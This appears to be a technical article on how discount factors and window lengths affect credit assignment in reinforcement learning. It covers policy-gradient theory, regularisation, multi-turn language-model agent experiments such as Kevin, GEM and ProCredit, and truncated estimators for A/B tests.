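Decay also introduces bias. If the same watering also led to the loss of two leaves 75 days later, it would lower the plain total by one leaf. But at γ = 0.95 the loss would have a weight of only about 0.02, so the watering would still score well on average.

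In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) distinguish between the decay constants in the goal, the policy update and the critic. They trained simulated robots to maximize total undiscounted reward, giving the critic a γ of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. The best-performing γ was always below 1, even though only γ = 1 matches the goal.

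Lower noise explains part of this, but apparently not all of it. Zhang and colleagues also gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which should have reduced the noise. The extra samples did roughly no harm with γ = 0.99, but significantly reduced performance on four of six tasks with γ = 1. This suggests that good predictions over a longer horizon are harder for a neural network to learn, even when noise is not the main problem.

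### The factor missing from policy-gradient code

A discounted goal weights rewards by their distance from the start of the episode. A reward k steps after an action at step t therefore has a weight of γᵗ⁺ᵏ, which is γᵗ times γᵏ. The windowed return includes γᵏ. To follow the gradient of the discounted goal, the program would also have to multiply the whole score by γᵗ, so that late actions count for less:

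scoreₜ = γᵗ · (discounted return from step t)

Most programs leave out γᵗ. They discount the returns but not the states the agent visits, so an action at step 500 counts as much as one at step 1. If they included the factor, with γ = 0.99, the action at step 500 would have a weight of 0.0066 and the agent would learn very little from it. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them left the factor out. Only one of the accompanying papers drew attention to this.

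One might hope that the shortened update follows the gradient of some other sensible goal. Nota and Thomas prove that it need not follow the gradient of any goal at all. Their example works like a tiny key-to-door task. The agent picks up a key with probability p₁, which depends on a weight θ₁. If it has the key, it opens the door with probability p₂, which depends on a separate weight θ₂, and earns +1. Writing p₁′ and p₂′ for the slopes of these probabilities, the expected update is

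- for θ₁: γ · p₁′ · p₂
- for θ₂: p₁ · p₂′

The update for θ₁ contains γ because the reward comes one step after the agent picks up the key, while the update for θ₂ doesn't because opening the door earns the reward immediately. If these two updates were the slopes of a single function, changing θ₂ would affect the slope along θ₁ as much as changing θ₁ affects the slope along θ₂. But the first effect is γ · p₁′ · p₂′ and the second is p₁′ · p₂′, which are equal only if γ = 1. Including the missing γᵗ would multiply the update for θ₂ by γ and make the two effects equal.

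An update can lack a goal in this sense and still lead somewhere good. In another example by Nota and Thomas, it leads to the worst possible policy. The agent chooses between A and B twice, with γ = 0, and a single weight controls both choices:

| Choice | First reward | Second reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | +1 | −2 | +100 |
| B both times | −1 | +2 | −100 |

The final reward depends only on the second choice. Always choosing A maximises both the first reward and the total. The common update, however, weights both choices equally and uses only their immediate rewards. B earns 4 points more than A at the second choice and only 2 fewer at the first, so training makes B ever more likely. Nota and Thomas set γ to zero for simplicity and note that longer tasks produce similar failures with γ at 0.99 or higher.

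In their October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas limit the result to the plain update with exact values and data from the current policy. Algorithms that reuse old data or add other terms need their own analysis. The update can be a true gradient in particular tasks, such as those with one-step episodes.

Later work explains why the shortcut usually does little harm. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) treats it as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total and proves that the error is at most proportional to 1 − γ. If the designer gradually raises γ towards 1, so that 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the learning rate, the method regains the usual convergence guarantees for the undiscounted goal.

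In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the common update with the correct gradient of the discounted goal. They too find that the error shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. If the policy is a table with separate entries for every state, and an episode can begin in any of them, the common update still reaches the best policy, sometimes faster than the correct one. This guarantee doesn't cover the example with choices A and B, where one weight controls several states, or neural networks, which share weights in the same way. In tests with small networks, the common update often learned faster than the correct one at low γ.

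Zhang and colleagues suggest that the late steps help a network learn useful features. When they switched the reward's sign partway through an episode, late steps no longer resembled early ones, and the version with γᵗ did better.

### Why a lower value can help when data are few

Even if the goal has a known discount, training with a lower one can give better results. In 2015 Jiang and colleagues studied programs that first estimate from data how the environment behaves and then compute the best policy for that estimate. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) restates the 2015 bound on the resulting loss, which has two parts. As the training γ falls, the part caused by using the wrong discount grows, but the part caused by errors in the estimate shrinks, because its main factor is 1/(1 − γ)². Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95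 makes that factor 25 times smaller. A lower γ also leaves fewer policies that could be optimal, and so fewer ways to exploit an error in the estimate.

Arumugam and colleagues repeated one of the 2015 experiments on random environments with ten states and a true γ of 0.99. Intermediate values of γ did best, and the best value rose as the program received more data. The bound is too loose for choosing γ. In the same kind of environment, choosing γ by the bound would give 0 below about 50,000 samples and 0.99 above about 900,000.

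Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed what a lower γ does to a critic that learns by temporal differences. Such a critic moves its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the true constant is γₑ and training uses a lower γ. Each update is then identical to one that uses γₑ and a penalty of

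c · V(s)², with c = (γₑ − γ) / (2γ)

once the rewards are multiplied by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. Going from 0.99 to 0.95 gives c ≈ 0.021. The penalty pulls every estimate towards zero, so chance errors in a small dataset do less damage. Statisticians call such a penalty a regulariser. A windowed return without a critic has no value estimates to penalise, so this benefit doesn't extend to it.

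In 1,000 random grid worlds, a lower γ clearly reduced the critic's error when data were scarce. Amit and colleagues found that the lower γ helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later described the same effect in terms of the environment. It reports that planning with a lower constant γₗ gives the same policy as keeping γ and assuming that each action sends the agent to a random state with probability ε = (γ − γₗ)/γ. The random jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Lowering the constant from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to a 4% chance of a jump. One weakness is that this 4% applies equally to a transition seen three times and one seen 3,000 times, although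 the estimate for the second should be much more reliable.

For logged data, *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) links a lower γ to pessimism about the estimated environment. According to its bound, γ should be lower when the dataset is small or covers the relevant situations poorly. This result and Amit and colleagues' finding that uneven data reduce the benefit of lowering γ can both hold, because they measured errors in value estimates, while the bound concerns the worst-case loss of the resulting policy.

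Lowering γ can also expose a mismatch that is negligible near γ = 1. Ahn, Shim and Lee (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon*, lowered γ in two algorithms that learn to copy an expert from recorded data. Their theory predicted a benefit, but performance on a simulated hopping robot fell steadily as γ fell. The algorithms' objective gave later steps less weight, but the component that recognised expert behaviour had learned from data in which every step counted equally. After Ahn and colleagues corrected the mismatch, tuning γ improved results on standard benchmarks.

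## What happened when language-model agents were trained with different decay constants

Three experiments with language-model agents compared per-turn decay constants (γ), and their results seem to conflict. A γ of 0.4 did better than 0.8 when a model wrote code for graphics processors, 0.9 did better than 0.999 when a model guessed a number, and 1 did better than 0.95 when models worked with simulated apps. The tasks differ in ways that matter for discounting, most importantly in whether the agent can decide when to stop.

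### Kevin: four attempts at a graphics program

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. In each four-turn episode, the model wrote a kernel, received feedback on errors and speed, and tried again. A kernel scored 0 if it was incorrect and 0.3 plus its speedup if it was correct. The speedup is the running time of a standard PyTorch version divided by the kernel's running time.

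Baronio and colleagues first considered two simpler rules. Scoring each turn by its own kernel gave no credit to early failures that led to fast kernels later. Giving every turn the best score in the episode ignored what each turn had contributed. They then discounted the later scores by γ per turn and took either the sum or the maximum, with γ = 0.4 or 0.8.

The following invented episode shows how the four rules differ. The second kernel runs at half PyTorch's speed and the fourth at 1.5 times its speed.

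| Turn | Kernel | Own score | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Maximum, γ = 0.4 | Maximum, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | 0 | 0.44 | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 2 | correct but slow | 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.95 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 3 | fails | 0 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 4 | correct and fast | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

With the sum and γ = 0.8, the slow kernel scores higher than the fast one because it gets credit for both kernels. With γ = 0.4, the fast kernel scores highest by a wide margin, and the failures before it still get some credit.

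Baronio and colleagues tested the trained models over eight turns, twice as many as in training. The model trained with the sum and γ = 0.4 did worse on the first turn but improved the most over the eight turns. The model trained with the maximum and γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. The researchers tried no other values of γ in this comparison and did not vary the number of turns in training because they lacked the computing power.

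They also compared the final model, trained with the sum and γ = 0.4, with a version trained to write a single kernel without feedback. Each model made 16 series of eight attempts at each of 100 new tasks and was scored on its fastest correct kernel for each task. Both models solved 82% of the tasks, but the mean speedup, counting unsolved tasks as zero, was 1.10 for the multi-turn model and 0.85 for the single-turn one. The original QwQ-32B reached 0.53. When each model instead made 128 separate attempts without feedback, the single-turn model had a slightly higher mean speedup, 0.70 compared with 0.65.

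The multi-turn model had therefore become better at improving its own earlier work. Decayed credit may have helped, but this comparison can't isolate its effect because only the multi-turn model practised with feedback during training.

### GEM: guessing a number

In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the game reveals whether the number is higher or lower. The training program computed a discounted return for every turn, then subtracted the batch mean and divided by the batch standard deviation.

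Lower values of γ led to shorter games. The average length moved towards log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 turns, which Liu and colleagues give as the optimum for binary search, where each guess halves the remaining range. But perfect halving needs only 4.9 guesses on average and at most six. In one game, an agent trained with γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left only 22. An agent trained with γ = 0.999 used all ten guesses and repeated a number.

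At γ = 0.9, the reward for winning on the sixth guess adds 0.59 to the first guess's score, while the reward for winning on the tenth adds 0.39, so the first guess gets about 50% more credit for the faster win. At γ = 0.999, the figures are 0.995 and 0.991, so this reward gives the agent almost no incentive to win sooner.

This explains why an agent might take ten turns instead of six, but not why it lost, since a win earns more than a loss even without discounting. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of an incentive for speed, but the agent may simply have learned less because its returns were noisier. One game isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

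### ProCredit: rewards for progress

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models (4, 9 and 35 billion parameters) on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. An agent completes a task if the final state of the apps passes a list of automatic checks. In one task, the agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, named Gym and Work. With only an outcome reward, an agent that leaves the Work alarm on gets zero, the same as an agent that changes nothing.

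ProCredit reruns the checks after every turn. Let Φₜ be the share of checks that pass after turn t. The reward for the turn is the change in that share, multiplied by a constant c:

rₜ = c · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with c = 0.5

In the alarm task, each correct change earns about 0.17, undoing one costs 0.17, and reading the list of alarms earns nothing. A completed task adds an outcome reward R = 1 at the last turn, T. The return from turn t is

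G(t) = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ · r_T + γᵀ⁻ᵗ · R

The window has no cut-off, so it always reaches the end of the episode. With γ = 1, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, and the return becomes R + c · (Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁), which is the outcome plus the progress still to come.

Suppose an agent reads the list, makes the three changes and declares the task complete. With γ = 1, its five turns have returns of 1.5, 1.5, 1.33, 1.17 and 1. Reading the list gets as much credit as the first change, which may have depended on it. With γ = 0.95, the returns are 1.27, 1.33, 1.23, 1.12 and 1, so reading the list gets less credit than the change that follows it.

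The agent makes eight attempts at each task. To score a turn, the program subtracts the mean return of all turns in all eight attempts. It then adds a GRPO-style score for the whole attempt, which compares the undiscounted total of outcome and progress across the group. Ma and colleagues tested both values of γ on 168 tasks and averaged over three training runs:

| Model | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GRPO |
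|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% | 72.8% |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% | 75.0% |

Discounting more than cancelled the benefit of the progress rewards for the two larger models, which did worse than with plain GRPO. The evidence is weaker for the smallest model because its gain of three points is only about twice the standard error. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with GiGPO, another method they used with the same progress rewards. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the completion rate from 57.0% to 74.4% for the largest model and from 69.8% to 75.3% for the middle one, but made almost no difference for the smallest.

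Ma and colleagues cite two earlier papers as arguing that a γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based training over many turns. But in one of them, *GEM*, Liu and colleagues treat the incompatibility as a defect of GRPO, not of discounting. They object that GRPO treats the whole interaction as one action, which fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly, so developers have to tune the turn limit to get efficient behaviour. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.9 in their own experiments on games and question answering.

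The other, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025), does report better results without discounting, but for PPO, which doesn't compare groups of attempts. In a small text adventure, a model with 1.5 billion parameters won 78% of games with γ = 1 and 66% with γ = 0.99, with the other listed settings unchanged. The test had only 100 games, so this gap is also about two standard errors. More importantly, Wang and Ammanabrolu discounted per token, and 0.99 per token gives a far shorter horizon than 0.99 per turn.

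### The length tax

Ma and colleagues explain the harm from discounting by what they call a length tax. Suppose an agent adds a turn that changes nothing, such as reading the alarm list again. Every later reward then arrives one step later. The return of any turn before the addition has two parts:

- E, the discounted rewards that arrive before the added turn
- L, the discounted value of everything that arrives after it

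Adding a turn multiplies each later reward by one more factor of γ. An earlier turn's return therefore changes from E + L to E + γL, a loss of (1 − γ) · L, where L is the contribution from rewards after the added turn and E is the rest. With γ = 0.95, one added turn reduces the later credit by 5%, and ten reduce it by about 40%. With γ = 1 there is no loss.

A useful extra turn reduces the discounted reward as much as a useless one, but it may also raise the chance of success. If the only reward comes at the end, one more turn is worthwhile at γ = 0.95 only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 5% of its current value, and ten more turns only if they raise it by more than about 67%. For example, ten turns of checking that raised the chance of success from 50% to 80% would lower the discounted value from 0.50 to 0.48, so an agent that maximised this value would skip the checks.

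The penalty on longer attempts is clearest when all eight attempts at a task succeed. Their whole-attempt scores are then equal, so only the turn scores can separate them. Ma and colleagues collected 456 such groups from training with γ = 0.95. The shortest attempt had the highest average turn score in 92% to 94% of groups, depending on the model. When they recomputed the scores for the same attempts with γ = 1, this share fell to between 5% and 16%. If length made no difference, it would be about 12.5%.

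The trained agents did take fewer turns. Ma and colleagues divided the test tasks into three levels of difficulty according to how often GRPO had solved them. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for γ = 1 and the second for γ = 0.95:

| Tasks | 4B, turns | 4B, success | 9B, turns | 9B, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3% → 92.6% | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2% → 88.6% |
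| Medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8% → 69.0% | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7% → 64.8% |
| Hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2% → 17.9% | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4% → 9.8% |

On hard tasks, the 9B model used seven fewer turns and succeeded half as often. Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps that medium and hard tasks required. This is plausible, but the 9B model also lost almost seven points on easy tasks, where they expected little change. The table can't show that more turns would have led to success, because an agent that misunderstands a task may both fail and stop early.

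A further experiment shows how much of the damage came from the preference for short successes. Ma and colleagues used γ = 0.95 only in groups where every attempt succeeded, and γ = 1 in all others. The completion rates were 71.7%, 73.6% and 74.3% for the smallest, middle and largest models. Compared with no discounting, the smallest model lost nothing, the middle one lost 4.5 points (10 under full discounting), and the largest lost 4.3 (13.5 under full discounting). More than half of the damage therefore seems to come from discounting groups with at least one failure. Discounting also penalizes length in those groups, but the penalty competes with the difference between success and failure, so a preference for the shortest success can't be the whole explanation.

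Discounting also gives the two parts of ProCredit's score different goals. The whole-attempt part gives a success after 30 turns the same credit as one after 15, while the turn part gives it less. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that scoring turns by the undiscounted total generally gives a biased gradient if the goal is discounted, because a reward k steps later gets an excess weight of 1 − γᵏ. AppWorld's completion rate, however, doesn't depend on how long the agent took, so the discounted part is biased relative to that goal.

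### Subtracting the mean before or after the sum

Group normalisation can penalise long episodes even without decay, depending on whether it subtracts the mean before or after adding up the rewards. *A²TGPO* (2026) gives the formula for a method that subtracts first. The method pools the rewards of all turns in all attempts at a task, subtracts the pooled mean from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then computes the discounted sum.

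Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, analyse this order for agents that hold conversations. Write μ for the mean reward per turn, σ for the standard deviation and M for the number of turns. The score of turn m is then

A(m) = [G(m) − μ · D(m)] / σ, with D(m) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴹ⁻ᵐ

D(m), the total weight of the remaining turns, appears because the program has subtracted μ once for each of them. The ideal baseline is V(s), the expected return from the current situation. Using μ · D(m) instead leaves an error of V(s) − μ · D(m), which changes with the turn's position.

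Suppose every attempt has ten turns, half of the attempts succeed, and the only reward is 1 for success at the end. The mean reward per turn is then 0.05. With γ = 1, the average return is 0.5 at every turn, but the program subtracts 0.5 at turn 1, 0.3 at turn 5 and only 0.05 at turn 10. The average score before division by σ should be 0 at every turn. It is 0 at turn 1, but +0.2 at turn 5 and +0.45 at turn 10. With γ = 0.95, the errors at those three turns are −0.09, +0.12 and +0.45, so decay changes the errors but does not remove them.

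If every turn earned the same average reward μ, the average return would equal μ · D(m) and the average error would be zero at every position. Individual situations could still be better or worse than average. Wang and colleagues point out that the same turn of a conversation may be a compromise in one attempt and a breakdown in another.

They prove that if the number of turns is fixed, the error is independent of the chosen action and so, like any other baseline, doesn't change the average direction of the update, apart from a bias that shrinks as the group grows. Its main drawback is extra noise. With the same rewards, their version of PPO achieved conversational goals 9.9 percentage points more often than GRPO, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the error alone.

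When the agent can end the episode, D(m) depends on its actions. Subtracting μ from every reward then penalizes each additional turn by μ. In the ten-turn example, this penalty would be 0.05 per extra turn, even with γ = 1. If the mean reward were negative, the agent would gain by prolonging the episode. Wang and colleagues assume a fixed number of turns in their proof, although their conversations could end early once the agent reached its goal.

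*Kevin*, *GEM*, *ProCredit* and *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) all sum the rewards and then subtract the mean return. This order avoids the per-turn penalty because it subtracts the same number from every return, so the losses in *ProCredit* must have another cause.

A single mean for all turns still adds noise. If every kernel in *Kevin* scored 1, the four sums with γ = 0.8 would be 2.95, 2.44, 1.80 and 1, with a mean of 2.05. The last turn's sum would be 1.05 below the mean, even though its kernel was as good as the others. With γ = 0.4, it would be 0.40 below. This gap is smaller relative to the kernel's own score, which may be one reason 0.4 worked better with the sum. Baronio and colleagues did not test this explanation.

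Basic GRPO avoids both problems by giving every turn the same score, but that score is also wrong for individual turns. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the error into two parts: the reward the agent earned before the turn, and the change in expected return since the start of the episode. Both are zero when an episode has only one turn.

### Why the results differ

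| | *Kevin* | *GEM* | *ProCredit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of γ | 0.4 and 0.8 | several, including 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.95 and 1 |
| Better value | 0.4, with the sum over eight turns | 0.9 | 1 |
| Length of an episode | always 4 turns in training | about 6 turns with good play | 14 to 34 turns on average, at most 50 |
| Can the agent finish early? | no | yes, by guessing correctly | yes, by declaring completion |
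| Main rewards | a score for every kernel | a correct guess | progress at each turn, and success |
| Weight of the last reward at turn 1 | 0.06 with γ = 0.4 | 0.59 with γ = 0.9 and six turns | 0.21 with γ = 0.95 and 31 turns |

The most convincing explanation is that extra turns are wasteful in some tasks and necessary in others. In the number game, the fastest strategy is also the most reliable, so a preference for speed improves the agent's play. In AppWorld, an agent often has to look things up before it can act, so it can fail if it stops early. In *Kevin*, the length penalty can't teach the model to stop early because every training episode has four turns.

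This explanation fits all three results, but none of the experiments tested it directly. Ma and colleagues came closest by comparing easy and hard tasks. However, they sorted existing tasks by success rate, and the hard ones may differ in more than the number of turns they need. A direct test would use tasks that differ only in how many turns a solution requires.

How often rewards arrive probably matters too. A kernel's score already measures much of what the developers wanted from that turn, so a low γ discards relatively little. In AppWorld, looking something up earns nothing by itself, and two thirds of the credit for a completed task comes from the outcome reward at the end. The credit for an early turn therefore depends heavily on later rewards, which a low γ shrinks.

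No experiment varied both the decay constant and the frequency of rewards. Wang and Ammanabrolu varied only the frequency, in another set of text adventures, with γ = 1 as their default. A model trained with PPO won 41% of games when rewarded only at the end, 29% when rewarded about every three steps, and 58% when rewarded at almost every step. More frequent rewards evidently don't always help, and these results don't show whether they make a lower γ safer.

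At γ = 0.95, a reward keeps 86% of its weight after three turns but only 21% after thirty, so the same value would have little effect in *Kevin* but discounts rewards heavily in AppWorld. Episode length alone can't explain the results, because *Kevin* had the shortest episodes and yet did better with much stronger decay. None of the three experiments varied the number of turns in training while keeping the task the same.

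The tested values also barely overlap. Baronio and colleagues did not test γ = 1, so 0.4 may have done better only because the alternative was poor. Ma and colleagues tried nothing between 0.95 and 1. At γ = 0.99, ten extra turns would reduce the later credit by about 10%, compared with 40% at 0.95. This smaller reduction might discourage pointless turns without making the agent skip necessary ones.

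## Where to end the window

*Kevin*, *GEM* and *ProCredit* compared decay constants, but every window in their experiments ran to the end of the episode. A designer who ends the window earlier must also choose its length. A longer window includes more of an action's late effects, but also more rewards the action didn't affect.

### What a cut-off loses

Suppose that no reward, positive or negative, is larger in size than R_max. The rewards after the window can then change the score by at most

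γʷ⁺¹ · R_max + γʷ⁺² · R_max + … = γʷ⁺¹ · R_max / (1 − γ)

Without a window, the sum can reach R_max / (1 − γ), so the cut-off loses at most a share γʷ⁺¹ of the largest possible return. To hold 95% of the exponential weight, a window needs n rewards, where γⁿ is at most 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln γ, rounded up

This gives 14 rewards for γ = 0.8, 59 for 0.95 and 299 for 0.99, about three effective horizons in each case. These counts include the action's own reward, so the window lengths w are 13, 58 and 298. Lengthening a window by one half-life halves the possible loss.

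The bound assumes the worst possible reward at every step after the window, but an error well within the bound can still reverse the sign of a score. For the deleted backup, with γ = 0.8 and w = 5, the bound is 13.1. The rewards after the window added up to only about −2.5, yet leaving them out made the deletion's score positive instead of negative.

The formula can also give the number of steps needed to keep the error within a chosen tolerance. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, use it to decide how long to run simulated robots. Their episodes stop at an artificial time limit, so the returns of the last steps lack rewards that would have followed. To keep this error below a tolerance τ, they run the robot for another ln(τ(1 − γ)/R_max) / ln γ steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return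 is 100. A tolerance of 5 requires 299 extra steps, and a tolerance of 1 requires 459.

Better feedback does not make up for a short window. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) study an agent that learns from people's comparisons of its behaviour. Their bound on its distance from the best policy has three terms. The first shrinks with more updates, the second shrinks with more judges per comparison, and the third is γᴴ/(1 − γ), where H is the length of the episodes that people see. Only longer episodes reduce the third term, but they reduce it exponentially, so H needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of updates. In their simulation, γ = 0.90 and H = 80, so this term is about 0.002, while returns can reach 10. The simulation therefore tests the effect of the number of judges but provides almost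 no evidence about truncation.

### What a longer window adds

Suppose each reward fluctuates with variance σ², independently of the others. Multiplying a reward by γᵏ multiplies its variance by γ²ᵏ, so the variance of the whole score is

σ² · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ²ʷ) = σ² · (1 − γ²⁽ʷ⁺¹⁾) / (1 − γ²)

Without decay, the variance of the return is (w + 1) · σ², so every added step contributes the same amount of noise. With decay, the variance levels off as the window grows, at 2.8σ² for γ = 0.8, 10.3σ² for 0.95 and 50σ² for 0.99.

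The noise variance depends on the squares of the weights, so it levels off sooner than the total weight as the window grows. At γ = 0.95, the first 30 rewards contribute 95% of the noise variance but only 79% of the weight. Extending the window from 30 rewards to 59 raises the variance by less than 5% and cuts the largest possible truncation loss from 21% to 5%, so stopping at 30 has little benefit at this decay constant. At γ = 0.99, by contrast, stopping at 30 removes more than half the variance of the full sum.

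Rewards in the same episode often rise and fall together, for example because a slow server spoils every step. Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this case. If every pair of fluctuations has correlation ρ, the variance is

σ² · [(1 − ρ) · S₂ + ρ · S₁²]

where S₁ is the sum of the weights and S₂ is the sum of their squares. Daley and colleagues derived the formula for returns that end in a value estimate, where the fluctuating quantities are the critic's errors, but the same algebra holds for plain rewards.

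With γ = 0.95 and w = 15, S₁ is 11.2 and S₂ is 8.3. The variance is 8.3σ² if rewards are independent, 20σ² if their correlation is only 0.1, and 125σ² if they are perfectly correlated. The formula for independent noise can therefore greatly underestimate the variance of a long window. A baseline would remove some of this shared noise if it took the slow server into account, but not if it were the same for every episode.

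### Which weights detect an effect best

To find out whether an action matters, one can compare the scores of episodes with and without it. The comparison works well if the action shifts the score by a large amount relative to the noise. Let eₖ be the change in expected reward that the action causes at delay k, and let cₖ be the weight of that delay in the score. With independent noise of equal variance, the ratio of shift to noise is

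Σ cₖ · eₖ / (σ · √(Σ cₖ²))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to the expected effects. A delay at which the action changes nothing should get no weight, because it would add only noise. If some delays are noisier than others, the best weight is the expected effect divided by the variance at that delay.

Exponential decay is the right shape if the expected effect shrinks by the same factor at every step. Some effects fade this way. Others happen only once, with the same chance at each step until they do. Suppose an agent introduces a bug, and each step from then on has a 20% chance of triggering it if no earlier step has. The chance that the bug is first triggered at delay k is 0.2 · 0.8ᵏ, so the best weights decay with γ = 0.8, as long as the uncertain timing adds little to the other noise.

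In the deleted-backup example, however, the best score uses only the reward at delay 6 if the loss always comes exactly six steps after the deletion. Detecting the loss equally reliably with a window from 0 to 6 takes 7 times as many episodes without decay, about 10 times as many with γ = 0.95, and about 39 times as many with γ = 0.8. Decay hurts because it gives the most weight to the six earlier rewards, which the deletion doesn't affect. Among windows that end at 6 with a γ between 0 and 1, the one without decay is best.

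Weights that are good for detecting an effect may be useless for measuring it. Suppose an action raises the return by 2 at delay 1 and lowers it by 1 at each of delays 2, 3 and 4, for a total of −1. The best weights for detection are 2, −1, −1 and −1, and they give a score of 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +7. The sum of the squared effects is always positive, so training with these weights would reward the action even though it does harm overall. Only equal weights on all the delays involved give the total. Exponential weights lie between equal weights and the best weights for detection. They never turn a single loss into a gain, but they can give the wrong total when gains come early and losses late.

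### Lengthening the window until the estimate settles

Usually nobody knows the effect at each delay in advance. Companies face the same problem when they run A/B tests, experiments that give a new version of a service to some users at random. A taxi platform might show a higher fare to half of its riders. If a rider declines, a driver stays free and can pick up the next rider sooner. The fare shown to one rider therefore affects other riders, and comparing only the riders' own outcomes misses this effect.

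Johari, Peng and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator*, add up the outcomes over a short window instead. At each of T steps, a coin flip decides whether to apply the treatment, so on average nothing but the treatment can explain a difference. Let Y be the outcome of a step. Their estimate of the treatment's effect is

(1/T) · Σᵤ sᵤ · (Yᵤ + Yᵤ₊₁ + … + Yᵤ₊w)

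where sᵤ is +2 if step u received the treatment and −2 if it did not. In other words, they compare the windowed returns of treated and untreated steps, with γ = 1. Windows near the end of the experiment stop at step T. The calculation needs only a record of treatments and outcomes, not the state of the system, and it works on a single long run.

The numbers +2 and −2 come from the policy gradient. The coin flip is a policy with one weight, the probability θ of treatment. At θ = 0.5, the gradient of the log-probability is 1/θ = 2 for treating and −1/(1 − θ) = −2 for not treating. The estimate therefore approximates the slope of the average outcome with respect to θ. Johari and colleagues use this slope to estimate the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, which would be exact if the average outcome were linear in θ.

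They prove bounds on the two kinds of error. In these bounds, M is the largest possible size of an outcome, and δ measures how strongly the treatment changes the next state, from 0 to 1. The mixing constant m, also between 0 and 1, limits how slowly the system forgets, since the influence of an earlier state shrinks by at least this factor at every step. Up to constant factors, the bounds are

- for the bias: M · δ² · (1 − mʷ)/(1 − m)² + M · δ · mʷ/(1 − m)
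- for the variance: M² · (w + 1)²/T + M² · m · (w + 1)/(T · (1 − m))

The first part of the bias comes from treating a curve as a straight line, and it grows with the window up to a limit. This part does not arise in training, because each update needs only the slope at the current policy. The second part is the effect that falls outside the window, and it shrinks as the window grows.

The variance bound grows with the square of the window's length, faster than in the formula for independent noise, because the estimator has no baseline. If every outcome were 1, every windowed return would be w + 1, and the estimate would be an average of random values of +2(w + 1) and −2(w + 1). Subtracting a baseline of w + 1 would remove all this noise.

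Johari and colleagues simulated a two-state system over 5,000 steps. They varied the mixing constant from 0.01 to 0.99 and ran 1,000 experiments for each of 20 values. The true effect averaged 2.05.

| Window length w | Average error, % of the true effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 28% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 47% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 411% | 10.2 |
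| whole run | 11,610% | 288 |

A window of 10 did about as badly as no window, but for the opposite reason. Up to w = 100, the standard deviation is about 0.1 times the window length, so the variance grows roughly with the square of the length. With a good baseline, the best window would probably have been longer than 3.

The bounds are too loose for choosing w, so Johari and colleagues recommend starting at w = 0 and lengthening the window one step at a time until the new estimate differs from the previous one by no more than its own standard error. If no estimate meets this condition, they recommend using w = 0.

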